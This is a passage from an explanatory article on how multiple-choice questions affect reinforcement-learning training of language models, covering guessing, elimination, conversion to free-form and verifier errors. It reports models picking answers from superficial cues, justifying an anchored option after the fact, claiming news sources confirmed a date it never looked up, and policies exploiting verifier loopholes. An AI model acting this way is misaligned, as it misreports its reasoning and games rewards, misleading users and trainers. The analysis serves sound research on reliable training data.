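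Some strategies use cues that have nothing to do with the subject. In one response in Balepur and colleagues' sample, a model favored 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. In another case, the hidden question asked how best to demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine, but only because it was the one item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the question wrong.

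These superficial cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones on ARC. When Balepur and colleagues also gave the models the questions, the models usually mentioned such cues after they had already solved the problem, so mentioning a cue doesn't necessarily mean a model relied on it.

A model can also settle on a plausible option and then construct a justification for it, which Liu and colleagues call option anchoring. They showed a model a painting and asked about the medium. When egg tempera was one of the options, the model described a matte finish and delicate colors as typical of egg tempera. When they replaced that option with "none of the above", the model described the texture and detail of the same painting as typical of oil paint. The options seem to have shaped how the model described the evidence as well as which answer it chose.

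### Adding options to questions that had none

Liu and colleagues also added options to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that normally has none. They gave each question the correct answer and five plausible distractors, then compared each model's score with what it would get by guessing blindly on the questions it couldn't otherwise answer. That expected score is p + (1 − p)/k, where p is the model's accuracy without options and k is the number of options, here 6. A model that answers 10% of the questions correctly without options would reach 25% by guessing on the rest. If it scored 40% on the multiple-choice version, the options would have added another 15 points beyond guessing. Models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the level expected from guessing, both on SimpleQA and on a similar test with images.

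One question was about the date a resolution against the governor of South Dakota was introduced. Without options, Qwen2.5-72B gave the wrong date, February 18, 2021. With options, it chose the correct date, February 24, 2022, and wrote that news sources and official records confirmed it, although it had not looked anything up.

The correct answer could be identified from the list of options alone. Five of the six dates were in February, five were in 2022, and the 24th was the only day to appear twice. Only the correct option combined all three. This can easily happen when someone writes distractors by changing one part of the right answer at a time. The pattern doesn't appear in the model's response, so the model may have chosen the date for another reason, such as a vague memory of it.

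### Taking the right answer away

If a model has worked out the answer, it should notice when that answer is missing from the options. Liu and colleagues tested this on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, by replacing the correct option with "none of the above". Models often reached the right answer in their reasoning but then chose a distractor instead of "none of the above". In one example, the reasoning pointed to "forest" but the model selected "home".

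| Model | Reasoning and choice disagree, original options | Reasoning and choice disagree, "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| InternVL3-78B | 17.6% | 54.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.9% | 63.8% |

These rates cover only questions that the model got right with the original options and wrong after the change, so such disagreements would be less common across all questions. Some also have more mundane causes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) studied small models on ordinary multiple-choice questions and found responses in which the model argued for one option but ended with the letter of another, or attached the wrong letter to the option it named.

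Liu and colleagues also noticed that models often chose the letter that had marked the correct answer before the change. This happened in 31% to 43% of MMMU cases, depending on the model, and they suggest that the models may have memorized the answers' positions. But on a four-option question, a model choosing at random among the three distractors would pick the old letter about a third of the time, so the MMMU figures are weak evidence of memorization. The rates on MMLU-Pro, 29% to 36%, are more striking because its questions have up to ten options, and choosing at random among nine distractors would give about 11%.

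Raman and colleagues made "none of the above" the correct answer in a quarter of their four-option questions and a distractor in the rest, so always choosing it would score no better than guessing. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it only 58% of the time when it was correct, and 6% of the time when another option was correct. With the question hidden, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, more than twice as often as it was correct. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the item as a trick question.

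Many of the models that Eltahir and colleagues tested could reject a set of options with no correct answer, but they were much more likely to do so when "none of these" was one of the options. The researchers first removed two of every five correct answers from their shared lists and told the models that they could answer "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still gave an answer to at least 87% of the questions whose correct answer had been removed. When "none of these" appeared as an option in an ordinary multiple-choice question, the rate fell to between 10% and 56% across all eleven text models.

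### Is elimination a fault?

Balepur and colleagues argue that a model can do well from the options alone without cheating. Rejecting a food chain because rabbits don't eat mice takes knowledge of biology, which is what the question was meant to test. Students with partial knowledge also rule out options this way in exams. Inferring a hidden question from its possible answers is arguably harder than answering it. On this view, the question in the kitchen example is badly written, and the fix is to choose options of the same kind so that none stands out.

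Elimination can also be logically sound. If exactly one of four options is correct and three are impossible, the fourth must be right. But this works only when the answer is guaranteed to be on the list, and in most real tasks it isn't. A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis doesn't usually supply four candidates and guarantee that one is correct. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of user conversations with chatbots in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions.

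For training, it matters whether the model could use the same knowledge without the list of options. The fact about rabbits would help with a free-form question about food chains, but noticing that a car engine doesn't belong in a kitchen would not help with chemistry. The refrigeration problem from earlier falls in between, because dividing the cooling load by each listed power applies a real definition but skips the thermodynamics the question was supposed to test. A reward based only on the letter is the same in all three cases. Elimination is a reasonable way to take a test, but a correct answer reached that way is weak evidence that the model could have produced the answer itself.

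### Correcting scores for chance

A common way to compare tests with different numbers of options is to rescale accuracy A so that blind guessing scores zero and a perfect result scores one:

$$A_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{A-1/k}{1-1/k}$$

Correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 70% to 60% with four options and to about 67% with ten. If a model can solve some of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its corrected score equals, on average, the share it can solve. For example, a model that can solve 40% of the questions would score 55% on a four-option test, which the correction turns back into 40%.

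The correction doesn't remove the benefit of elimination. Suppose the same model can rule out two of the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer. It then gets half of those questions right, which raises its overall score to 70% and its corrected score to 60%, although it still knows only 40% of the answers. Cues in the options also inflate the corrected score. Raman and colleagues used this scale to compare MMLU, which has four options, with the harder MMLU-Pro. Most models scored above zero even when they saw only MMLU-Pro's options, and reasoning models did better there than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

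A model that habitually chooses one letter can also appear to know the answers. In Ovcharov's test with the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, or about 6% after the chance correction. But it had answered A on 92% of the questions, and A was correct unusually often. Ovcharov calculated the score each model would get from its letter preferences alone, and subtracted that instead of the chance score. For Llama, this score was 28.7%, which left only half a percentage point. GPT-5.6 chose the four letters about equally often, and still scored 26.5 points above what its preferences would produce.

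Chance correction works on averages, so it can't identify which correct answers were lucky guesses. It would also make no difference as a reward in GRPO, because rescaling every reward for a question this way changes the group's mean and standard deviation to match. Each rollout would keep the same advantage, so lucky guesses would be reinforced as much as before.

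## Why do dataset builders remove or rewrite multiple-choice questions?

Developers who want to stop rewarding lucky guesses and elimination usually drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as free-form ones, because rescaling the reward doesn't help. Rewriting them this way is called conversion.

### Who drops, rewrites or keeps them

The Chinese company Moonshot simply left out multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions when building the dataset for its reasoning model, because a model can reason incorrectly and still be marked correct on them (*Kimi k1.5*, 2025). For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) removed the multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions from a set of more than 640,000 math problems, then rewrote many of the multiple-choice questions and put them back.

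Others rewrote multiple-choice questions from the start. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), also known as Seed-Thinking-v1.5, turned them into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long responses, does the same and also converts true/false and proof questions. *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) rewrote finance exam questions.

By contrast, the 22,000 science questions in *DeepSeek-R1* are all multiple-choice. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open NVIDIA model, lists 135,000 difficult multiple-choice questions in science and technology, more than its 121,000 math problems. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a later model in the same family, reuses these questions and adds harder science problems.

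| Report | Multiple-choice questions | Stated reason | Formats compared in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | Dropped | Correct answers after wrong reasoning | No |
| Albalak and colleagues | Dropped, then partly rewritten | 25–50% chance of guessing correctly | No |
| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Rewritten | Guessing | No |
| *UloRL* | Rewritten | Guessing without understanding | No |
| Pang and colleagues | Rewritten | Few possible answers; rewriting also adds questions | No |
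| Akter and colleagues | Used in both formats | Different formats may prompt different reasoning | Yes |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Kept | Objective, consistent assessment (stated for logic questions) | No |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Kept | None stated | No |

NVIDIA also supports the free-form format. For an earlier stage of Nano's training, in which the model imitated worked solutions, NVIDIA generated multiple-choice questions from scientific articles and converted them to free-form questions. It released part of its science data in both formats, and NeMo Gym, its open collection of training environments, has an environment for each. In the free-form environment, a language model judges whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

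### Kimi's guess test

A dataset without multiple-choice questions can still contain free-form questions with guessable answers. To find them, *Kimi k1.5* had a model guess the answers to general questions without writing any reasoning, and discarded any question the model got right within eight attempts. The paper reports that eight attempts removed most of the easily exploited questions, but gives no figures.

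If each guess succeeds with probability p, the test removes a question with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The cubic equation in the earlier example has one, two or three distinct real roots, so if the model picks one of these numbers at random each time, the test removes the question 96% of the time. With random guessing, it removes a question whose answer is a whole number from −10 to 10 about 32% of the time, and one whose answer is from 0 to 999 less than 1% of the time. It would remove a four-option question 90% of the time, so it would remove most multiple-choice questions even without a separate rule against them.

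The test can't distinguish guessing from knowledge, because a model that remembers a fact will also answer correctly without reasoning. The result also depends on which model guesses, as Ovcharov's filtered exam questions showed.

### Big-Math's 47,000 rewritten questions

Albalak and colleagues used two filters to flag 117,018 multiple-choice questions, more than 80% of them from Chinese school exams. One filter searched for lists labeled A to D or 1 to 4, after deleting strings such as the "ABCD" in "rectangle ABCD". The other was a language model, which they refined until it caught over 98% of multiple-choice questions. They deliberately made the filters strict, accepting that they would discard some free-form questions too.

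The flagged questions included many human-written competition problems that they didn't want to lose. They therefore used Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to rewrite the multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. Extract the mathematical concepts, the given quantities and the goal. Plan how to rephrase the question and what form the answer should take, such as a volume in cubic centimeters.
2. Write a free-form question from this information.
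3. Judge the new question. It must keep all the original information and add none, make sense without the options, and state the answer format clearly. It must also have enough possible answers that it isn't still multiple choice in effect.
4. Check that the output contains everything the earlier steps should have produced.

This produced 88,983 questions. Albalak and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-8B try each one eight times and the 405B model try it three times. They kept a question if either model reached the reference answer at least once, unless the smaller model was right every time. That left 48,698 questions. The filters they used for the rest of the dataset reduced these to 47,010, about 40% of the questions originally flagged.

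Having two models attempt the questions helps catch bad rewrites. If a rewrite has changed a quantity or dropped a condition, the old reference answer is probably wrong, and neither model is likely to produce it. But the procedure also removes some of the hardest sound questions, because neither model can solve them. The number of olympiad questions added back was about 71% of the number the filter had flagged, compared with 36% for the school exams, perhaps because more of the school questions were too easy. The final set is still fairly difficult, as Llama-3.1-8B solved about half of the questions less than 40% of the time.

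### FEVO's questions made from options

Pang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite their finance questions. They also turned different options of the same question into separate free-form questions, which gave them more training data. They then kept only questions that could be solved, included all the necessary context, made a single clear request, and had an answer that was easy to compare with a response. This left 32,000 questions.

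Turning an option into its own question can make it easier to guess than the original question. Suppose an exam asks which of four transactions raises a company's current ratio, which is its short-term assets divided by its short-term debts. A rewriter could ask about the effect of each transaction separately, but the ratio can only rise, fall or stay the same, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time instead of 25%. Asking for the new ratio as a number would avoid this. Big-Math's third step is meant to reject questions with so few possible answers, but none of the four FEVO criteria covers them.

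### ReVeL's four types of question

ReVeL ("Rewrite and Verify by LLM"), a method from Liu and colleagues, sorts multiple-choice questions by type of answer before rewriting them. A rule first picks out questions with numeric answers, and a small language model sorts the rest into three groups. Each type has its own rewriting instructions and way of checking answers.

| Type | Original question | Rewritten question | Reference answer | Check |
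|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Find a refrigerator's COP and power, with three pairs of values | Give the COP and the power in kilowatts, separated by a comma | 4.87, 30.8 | Compare numbers |
| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? Four carmakers, or "not shown" | Who made the vehicle in the picture? | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG | Match any listed name |
| Open answer | Complete a sentence about what Goya was doing when he created a work | What professional position did Goya hold when he created it? | Court painter to the king of Spain | Model judge |
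| Per-option true/false | Choose the correct description of how a car is behaving | Mark each of five descriptions true or false | True, False, False, False, False | Match the list |

Even a successful rewrite can change how hard a question is. The original options for the Goya question included political exile in England and studying in Rome. Asking for a "professional position" rules out both, so the new wording gives away part of the answer.

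After rewriting, rules can grade 72% to 96% of the questions in each of the four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues converted, and only the open answers need a model judge. The highest figure is for EMMA, a test of reasoning about scientific images, but half of its rewritten questions are true/false lists that still show every option. Liu and colleagues used these lists for questions about molecules written as text strings so that they wouldn't need a language model to judge the chemistry.

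### Questions that need their options

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the ones that do, and only 48.9% of 1,000 questions sampled from MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of the 900 in MMMU's validation set qualified. Hand checks of a sample of the model's judgments found error rates of 2% to 4%.

The unsuitable questions fall into four groups. Some refer to the options, as in "which of the following", some are unfinished sentences that an option is supposed to complete, and some ask for an opinion. Others have several correct answers, only one of which appears among the options. For example, a question that asks for a symptom of influenza has one correct answer if fever is the only symptom listed. Without the options, "cough" is equally correct, but a verifier whose reference answer is "fever" would reject it.

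Dataset builders can discard or reword multiple-choice questions. Akter and colleagues discarded those that were incomplete without their options. Discarding them avoids bad rewrites but changes what the training set covers, because it removes questions that require comparing statements and keeps most calculation questions.

Rewording makes more questions usable without their options. ReVeL used true/false lists for only 19.9% of MMLU-Pro and 18.2% of MMMU, although more than half of the questions in each benchmark couldn't stand alone as written. By these counts, roughly a third of the questions needed new wording before their options could be removed. Rewording can alter a question's meaning or add invented content, which Guo and colleagues cite as a reason to leave multiple-choice questions as they are. They also object to losing the distractors, which they consider useful for training.

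### The bias toward "true"

True/false lists preserve the questions that depend on their options, but a model must judge each statement separately and can no longer look for the best one. In most of the lists that models got wrong, they marked more than one statement true. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward "true" under this format.

Their measure is weaker evidence of such a bias than it seems. If only one of five statements is true, there are 31 wrong ways to label the list, and 26 of them mark more than one statement as true. A model that labeled each statement at random, with equal odds of true and false, would therefore make this kind of error in 84% of its wrong answers, close to the highest rate Liu and colleagues found, 86%. For four statements, the figure would be 73%. A clearer test would compare how often models label false statements as true with how often they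 label true ones as false.

The errors show that models often fail to use the fact that only one statement is correct, which isn't stated in the rewritten question about the car. In training, a verifier that requires the whole list to match gives zero reward to a response that marks the correct statement and one other as true. This encourages the policy to learn that only one statement is true. With five statements, it can then guess the right list 20% of the time, the same chance rate described earlier.

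### When the verifier rejects a correct answer

Rule-based math verifiers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject some correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three popular verifiers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. On Skywork-OR1, a set of difficult problems, they recognized only 78% of the correct answers. Averaged over two models that reason at length, the figure was 92%, lower than for weaker models. The paper's explanation is that stronger models can solve problems with more complex answers, which the rules often misjudge. Rule-based verifiers may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves.

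Some of the mistakes are trivial. *TinyV* (2025) collects examples from the Big-Math dataset, whose builders chose problems whose answers are easy to verify. In one example, the reference answer was "f(x) = 2 x" and the model left out the spaces. In another, the model wrote ∞ where the reference had +∞.

Outside mathematics, rule-based verifiers can do even worse than the 35% to 58% mentioned earlier. *General-Reasoner* (2025) examined 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct across many subjects. A rule-based verifier accepted only 22.2% of them on average, while a language model trained to verify answers accepted 78.7%. Disagreements with Gemini were most common when the answer was a list or a piece of text. The rules came from a library for checking math, so rules written for other subjects might do better. Gemini may also have accepted some wrong answers.

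Medical terms often have synonyms. When Guo and colleagues generated new distractors for medical questions, some were the correct answer under another name, such as "thiamine" for vitamin B1 or "temporal arteritis" for giant cell arteritis. A free-form verifier has to treat such names as equivalent, or it will mark correct answers wrong.

Under GRPO, when the verifier rejects a correct answer, training discourages the reasoning that led to it. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, but the verifier rejects one because of its wording. The three accepted rollouts each have an advantage of +1.29, while the rejected one and the four wrong ones each have −0.77. Training then favors the accepted wording as well as the correct answer. This may do little lasting harm if the policy learns to write answers in the form the verifier expects. But if the verifier rejects every correct answer in the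 group, all eight rewards are zero and the question has no effect.

Multiple-choice and free-form questions can be roughly compared using Rad and colleagues' quantity J, which is the probability of rewarding a good response minus the probability of rewarding a bad one. A free-form verifier that accepts 78% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.78. A four-option question with blind guessing has a J of 0.75, so converting it to free-form would barely improve the reward. If the verifier accepts 92% of correct answers, its J is slightly above the 0.9 of a ten-option question. If it accepts only 22.2%, its J is far below the 0.5 of a two-option question.

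J treats errors as random, so this comparison doesn't account for a policy getting better at eliminating wrong options. It therefore probably understates the benefit of conversion.

### Better verifiers and simpler answers

Developers can reduce false rejections by using a language model as the verifier. *Seed1.5-Thinking* describes two such verifiers from ByteDance. The first compared the response with the reference answer and returned yes or no. It sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts on equivalent answers such as 2¹⁹ and 524,288, and a policy could exploit its loopholes. The second reasoned at length before deciding, which takes a lot of extra computing power. On the training examples, the first verifier scored above 98% and the second above 99%. On 456 difficult cases labeled by people, they scored 82.7% and 99.3%, a much larger gap because the developers had chosen cases on which the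 first verifier was unreliable.

Combining rules with a model judge is cheaper than using the judge for every answer. Liu and colleagues compared ReVeL, which combines the two, with GPT-4.1 mini judging alone on 600 responses from three models. ReVeL's verdicts were correct 98.5% of the time and the model judge's 97.3%, a difference of about seven responses. ReVeL accepted 0.3% of incorrect answers, compared with 2.0% for the model judge. On MMMU, the model judge was more accurate (97.3% compared with 96.0%) because ReVeL rejected 6.8% of correct answers and the judge rejected none. Many of ReVeL's remaining errors involved notation, such as a range that could be written with either a tilde or the word "to".

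Pang and colleagues also start with rules and use a language model only when the rules reject a long answer. This can recover correct answers with unexpected wording, but it can't detect wrong answers that the rules accept.

Builders can also rewrite or remove questions to get simpler answers. *Seed1.5-Thinking* describes changing math problems to have whole-number answers whenever possible, since these are easier to grade, though they can also be easier to guess. *UloRL* reports removing questions with several parts, because a model may solve every part but leave some out of its final summary. Albalak and colleagues also removed multi-part questions, so they would probably have excluded the refrigeration problem, which requires two numbers.

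### Stated reasons and training tests

Most builders say they remove answer options because the options make guessing easy, but they don't test how the format affects the trained model. *Kimi k1.5* reports that models reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning, which is evidence that the reward can be wrong, but not that a model trained without such questions reasons better. *DeepSeek-R1* says it uses options to make grading consistent, and it doesn't test how they affect training either.

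The final FEVO model averaged 85.0% across seven benchmarks, while a model that Pang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 77.8%. They used the converted questions for both models, so the difference reflects the final model's additional training on financial texts and worked solutions, along with a different starting model, rather than conversion.

Three groups compared the formats in training. Akter and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of multiple-choice and free-form questions and another on a version with all the options removed, and the second model had higher overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared training on original questions about images with training on their ReVeL rewrites, and the rewrites also led to higher overall accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared original medical questions with three kinds of conversion: deleting the options from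 every question, deleting them only where the question still made sense, and having a language model rewrite each question. Conversion helped one of their two models, but it made almost no difference to the other or slightly hurt it.

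## What happens when the same questions are trained in both formats?

Researchers have compared the two formats on questions about images, medicine, general academic subjects and satellite photographs. Liu and colleagues found that free-form training gave much better results on free-form tests. The other groups found average differences of about 1.5 points or less, and multiple choice was slightly ahead in one group's results. Most of the disagreement comes from how the groups tested their models and what else was in the training data.

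### Questions about images

Liu and colleagues used GRPO, with eight rollouts per question, to train the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images and text. They took about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a visual reasoning dataset. They trained one copy of each model on these questions as written and another on the ReVeL rewrites. They trained two more copies on the same sets plus the questions that were already free-form in ViRL.

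They tested every model on four benchmarks, each in its original multiple-choice form and in a free-form version produced by ReVeL. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | 3B, multiple-choice tests | 3B, free-form tests | 7B, multiple-choice tests | 7B, free-form tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.6 | 21.3 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 40.5 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 24.7 |
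| Multiple-choice plus ordinary free-form | 41.8 | 21.8 | 47.8 | 29.5 |
| Rewritten questions | 40.7 | 28.0 | 46.8 | 34.0 |
| Rewritten plus ordinary free-form | 40.9 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 33.0 |

Training with or without options made little difference to scores on the multiple-choice tests. After training on the free-form rewrites, the 7B model scored one point lower, which could easily be sampling error, and the 3B model scored slightly higher.

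On the free-form tests, the 7B model's score fell 3.8 points after multiple-choice training and rose 5.5 points after training on the rewrites, a gap of 9.3 points. Averaged over both kinds of test, its score barely changed with multiple-choice training (36.1% before, 36.3% after) but rose to 40.4% with the rewrites.

Adding ViRL's ordinary free-form questions to the multiple-choice ones brought the 7B model's free-form score back up to 29.5%, one point above its starting score, without lowering its multiple-choice scores. The free-form score therefore fell only when the model trained on multiple-choice questions alone.

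### How much of the gain is familiarity?

ReVeL produced both the free-form training questions and the free-form tests. Unlike a model trained to answer with option letters, a model trained on the rewrites had therefore practiced the answer formats used in the tests, including comma-separated lists of true and false.

This could matter a lot on EMMA, where half of the rewritten questions are true/false lists. After training on the rewrites, the 3B model's score rose from 5.7% to 18.6% on the free-form version, but only from 27.4% to 29.8% on the multiple-choice version. The 7B model's score rose from 10.2% to 17.1% on the free-form version and stayed at about 29% on the multiple-choice version.

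Once a model learns that only one statement per list is true, it can treat the list as an ordinary multiple-choice question. If the 3B model did this and was right as often as on the original questions, it would gain about 15 points on EMMA from the lists alone. Its actual gain was 12.9 points, so the whole improvement could come from learning how the lists work.

With EMMA excluded, training on the rewrites still raised the free-form average by 5.0 points for the 7B model and 4.6 for the 3B model. The other three tests also include questions that list answer options, but fewer of them. MME-RealWorld, which uses detailed real-world images, has the fewest, at 12.6% of its questions, and the 7B model gained 6.0 points there. If that whole gain came from questions with listed options, the model's accuracy on them must have risen by about 48 points. This is possible but unlikely, so some of the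 gain probably came from questions that the model had to answer in its own words. Separate scores for each type of question would show whether it did.

Another result suggests that familiarity with ReVeL's formats played some part. Adding ViRL's ordinary free-form questions lowered the free-form score by about a point for both models. If the rewrites had simply taught free-form answering, the extra questions should have helped, or at least done no harm. A drop that small could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the added questions diluted practice with ReVeL's formats.

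The damage from multiple-choice training also depends on the test. In a separate evaluation, Liu and colleagues used only questions that make sense without their options, and removed the options. These scores are not comparable with those in the table because the questions differ. Multiple-choice training lowered the 7B model's free-form score on MMMU, the college-level image test, from 21.4% to 17.1%, but barely changed its score on MMLU-Pro, from 27.6% to 27.0%. The 3B model lost less than a point on either test. On ReVeL's version of MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the 7B model's score had fallen from 39.0% to 32.4%. Part of that larger fall may be only because a model trained to answer with letters performs poorly on the rewritten answer formats.

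The gain is not specific to ViRL. After training on about 15,000 rewritten questions from another collection, Mixed-R1, the 7B model averaged 47.8% on the multiple-choice tests and 32.4% on the free-form ones. But ReVeL also wrote those training questions, so the result does not show whether familiarity with ReVeL's wording explains the gain.

### Medical exam questions

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on roughly 10,000 four-option questions from MedQA and on each of the three free-form conversions in the table. The language model that rewrote the questions was told to keep every detail of the clinical case. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

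| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original multiple-choice questions | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Options deleted from every question | 40.8 | 50.5 |
| Options deleted, questions that depended on them dropped | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 40.4 | 50.5 |

The format made no clear difference for Qwen, but all three conversions raised Llama's scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The researchers' own method, which keeps the options but replaces weak distractors, beat every conversion on both models.

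Deleting the options from every question worked about as well as the more careful conversions, even though some questions make no sense without their options. Many of these questions probably had no effect on training, because a question doesn't change the model when all eight rollouts miss the reference answer.

Each figure in the table comes from a single training run. Guo and colleagues repeated two of their setups three times, and the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. If the conversions vary by a similar amount, Llama's gains are probably real and Qwen's differences are mostly noise. However, the repeated runs listed as training on the original questions averaged 39.3% for Qwen and 48.6% for Llama, almost exactly the scores of the untrained models, and the match holds on each of the five tests. The column may be mislabeled. If the label is correct, training on the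 original questions did not improve the models' scores, and every conversion did better.

These tests could hardly have detected the kind of loss that appeared in the image experiments, because none of them required a model to come up with a diagnosis or the name of a drug. Four of the five are multiple-choice. The fifth, PubMedQA, doesn't list options, but its questions about research abstracts can only be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe".

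The results do show that training without options needn't hurt a model on multiple-choice exams. Llama's clearest gain was on held-out MedQA questions, where it scored 62.1% after training with options and between 64.4% and 65.2% after training without them. These questions have the same format as the original training questions, so familiarity with the format should have favored training with options.

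The difference between the two models may come from how much medicine they knew at the start. On MedQA, Qwen began at 47.2% and Llama at 59.1%, or about 30% and 45% after correction for guessing. Without the options, Qwen would more often score zero on all eight answers to a question, so it would have fewer questions to learn from. This is only a guess, because the models also differ in other ways.

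The algorithm may have made the original questions less harmful too. It compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation, so a rare lucky guess gets less extra weight than in standard GRPO.

### Removing the options from half of a broad mixture

Akter and colleagues compared formats within a much broader dataset. Their mixture contained each source in proportion to its size, so about half of the questions were multiple-choice and the rest were free-form questions in mathematics and other subjects. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on this mixture with GRPO, and another after deleting all the answer options.

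The model trained only on free-form questions averaged 56.9% over seven tests, compared with 55.7% for the model trained on a mix of both formats, though the results on individual tests are less clear. The paper attributes the improvement to the fact that the model could no longer earn rewards by guessing.

| Test | Mixed formats | All free-form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.2 | 74.6 | +1.4 |
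| MMLU-Pro | 54.8 | 54.4 | −0.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.1 | 39.1 | +1.0 |
| AGIEval | 60.0 | 59.3 | −0.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.5 | 29.2 | +2.6 |
| MATH-500 | 77.0 | 76.6 | −0.4 |
| AMC23 | 60.0 | 65.0 | +5.0 |

Four scores rose and three fell. AMC23 accounts for 0.7 of the 1.2-point average gain, but it has only 40 competition problems, so its five-point rise means two more correct answers. The most convincing improvement is on SuperGPQA, a far larger test covering 285 graduate-level disciplines.

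Other runs in the same project suggest that a difference of 1.2 points can arise for reasons unrelated to format. Akter and colleagues also trained on a mixture with two multiple-choice questions for every free-form one, which averaged 56.9%, and on another with the ratio reversed, which averaged 57.5%. The original mixture scored more than a point below either, even though its share of every source lies between theirs, which should have put its score between theirs as well.

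The source of the questions can matter far more than whether they have answer options. When the same group trained the model on one dataset at a time, multiple-choice questions from MMLU lowered its average score by ten points, to 34.8%. Training instead on another multiple-choice set, written by language models, raised the average slightly from its starting point, to 45.7%.

### Satellite images

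The one comparison that favored multiple choice used an unusual version of it. In *Asking like Socrates* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about satellite and aerial images. Existing datasets for this task consist mostly of yes/no and other simple questions, which are easy to guess. They also tend to have many questions about each image, so the researchers combined these into harder questions. Each new question listed 10 to 15 question-answer pairs about one image, with some of the answers made wrong, and asked the model to select every pair that matched the image.

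The reward was the share of pairs the model judged correctly, either by selecting a true pair or leaving out a false one. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the original questions, one at a time. They tested both versions on RSVQA, a set of ordinary questions about satellite images, sampling five answers to each question.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the majority answer | At least one of five correct |
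|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 74.7 | 76.9 | 90.9 |
| Select all matching pairs | 75.2 | 78.3 | 92.5 |

The model had an average accuracy of 69.5% before this stage of training, so the original questions provided more than 90% of the improvement that the new ones did. The rewards differed more noticeably, rising slowly and swinging widely with the original questions but climbing smoothly with the new ones. Shao and colleagues conclude that multiple choice gives a more stable signal.

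Averaging alone would produce much of this stability. If the original question is yes/no, random choices earn half the reward on average in both formats. But a single yes/no question gives a reward of either 0 or 1, and the new reward averages about 12 judgments. If the judgments are independent, this reduces the random variation by a factor of about 3.5. The new questions should also waste fewer rollouts. The researchers sampled four per question, and a model that gets a yes/no question right 90% of the time would give four identical answers in about two-thirds of groups, so it would learn nothing from those groups. With 12 judgments in each response, the four totals will usually differ.

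A study of video questions also suggests that the partial credit mattered more than the options. *Reinforcing Video Reasoning with Focused Thinking* (Dang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed questions with one correct option into questions that could have several. When only a perfect selection earned reward, the rewards varied more than with single-answer questions. Giving partial credit to selections that were incomplete but contained no wrong option reduced the variation. For example, choosing B when B and D were both correct earned half the reward.

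### Why the results disagree

The comparisons look more consistent when the tests are separated by format. The next table shows the score from free-form training minus the score from multiple-choice training, in percentage points. It counts PubMedQA as free-form and omits AGIEval because it mixes question types.

| Comparison | Multiple-choice tests | Free-form tests |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 3B | +0.2 | +8.3 |
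| Liu and colleagues, 7B | −1.0 | +9.3 |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen2-7B | −0.3 to +0.1 | −1.3 to +0.4 |
| Guo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.0 to +1.6 | +0.5 to +1.0 |
| Akter and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | +1.2 | +2.3 |
| Shao and colleagues, 7B | Not tested | −0.4 |

On multiple-choice tests, neither training format beat the other by more than 1.6 points in any comparison. The large differences were all on free-form tests, and all came from the one study whose training questions and tests used the same unusual answer formats.

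Even a tie on multiple-choice tests may make multiple-choice training look better than it is, because some of what it teaches is how to take such a test. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GRPO training on multiple-choice questions about audio recordings raised the accuracy of Qwen2-Audio-7B on MMAU, an audio benchmark, from 45.2% to 60.0%. The share of its answers that weren't among the options fell from 17.2% to 7.6%, while the share that picked a wrong option fell only from 37.6% to 32.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the accuracy gain therefore matches the drop in answers that weren't among the options. Most of the gain remained when the researchers replaced the recordings with silence, but little remained when they removed the options. Stronger models have less to gain from learning to pick a listed option. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave an unlisted answer only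 0.4% of the time before such training.

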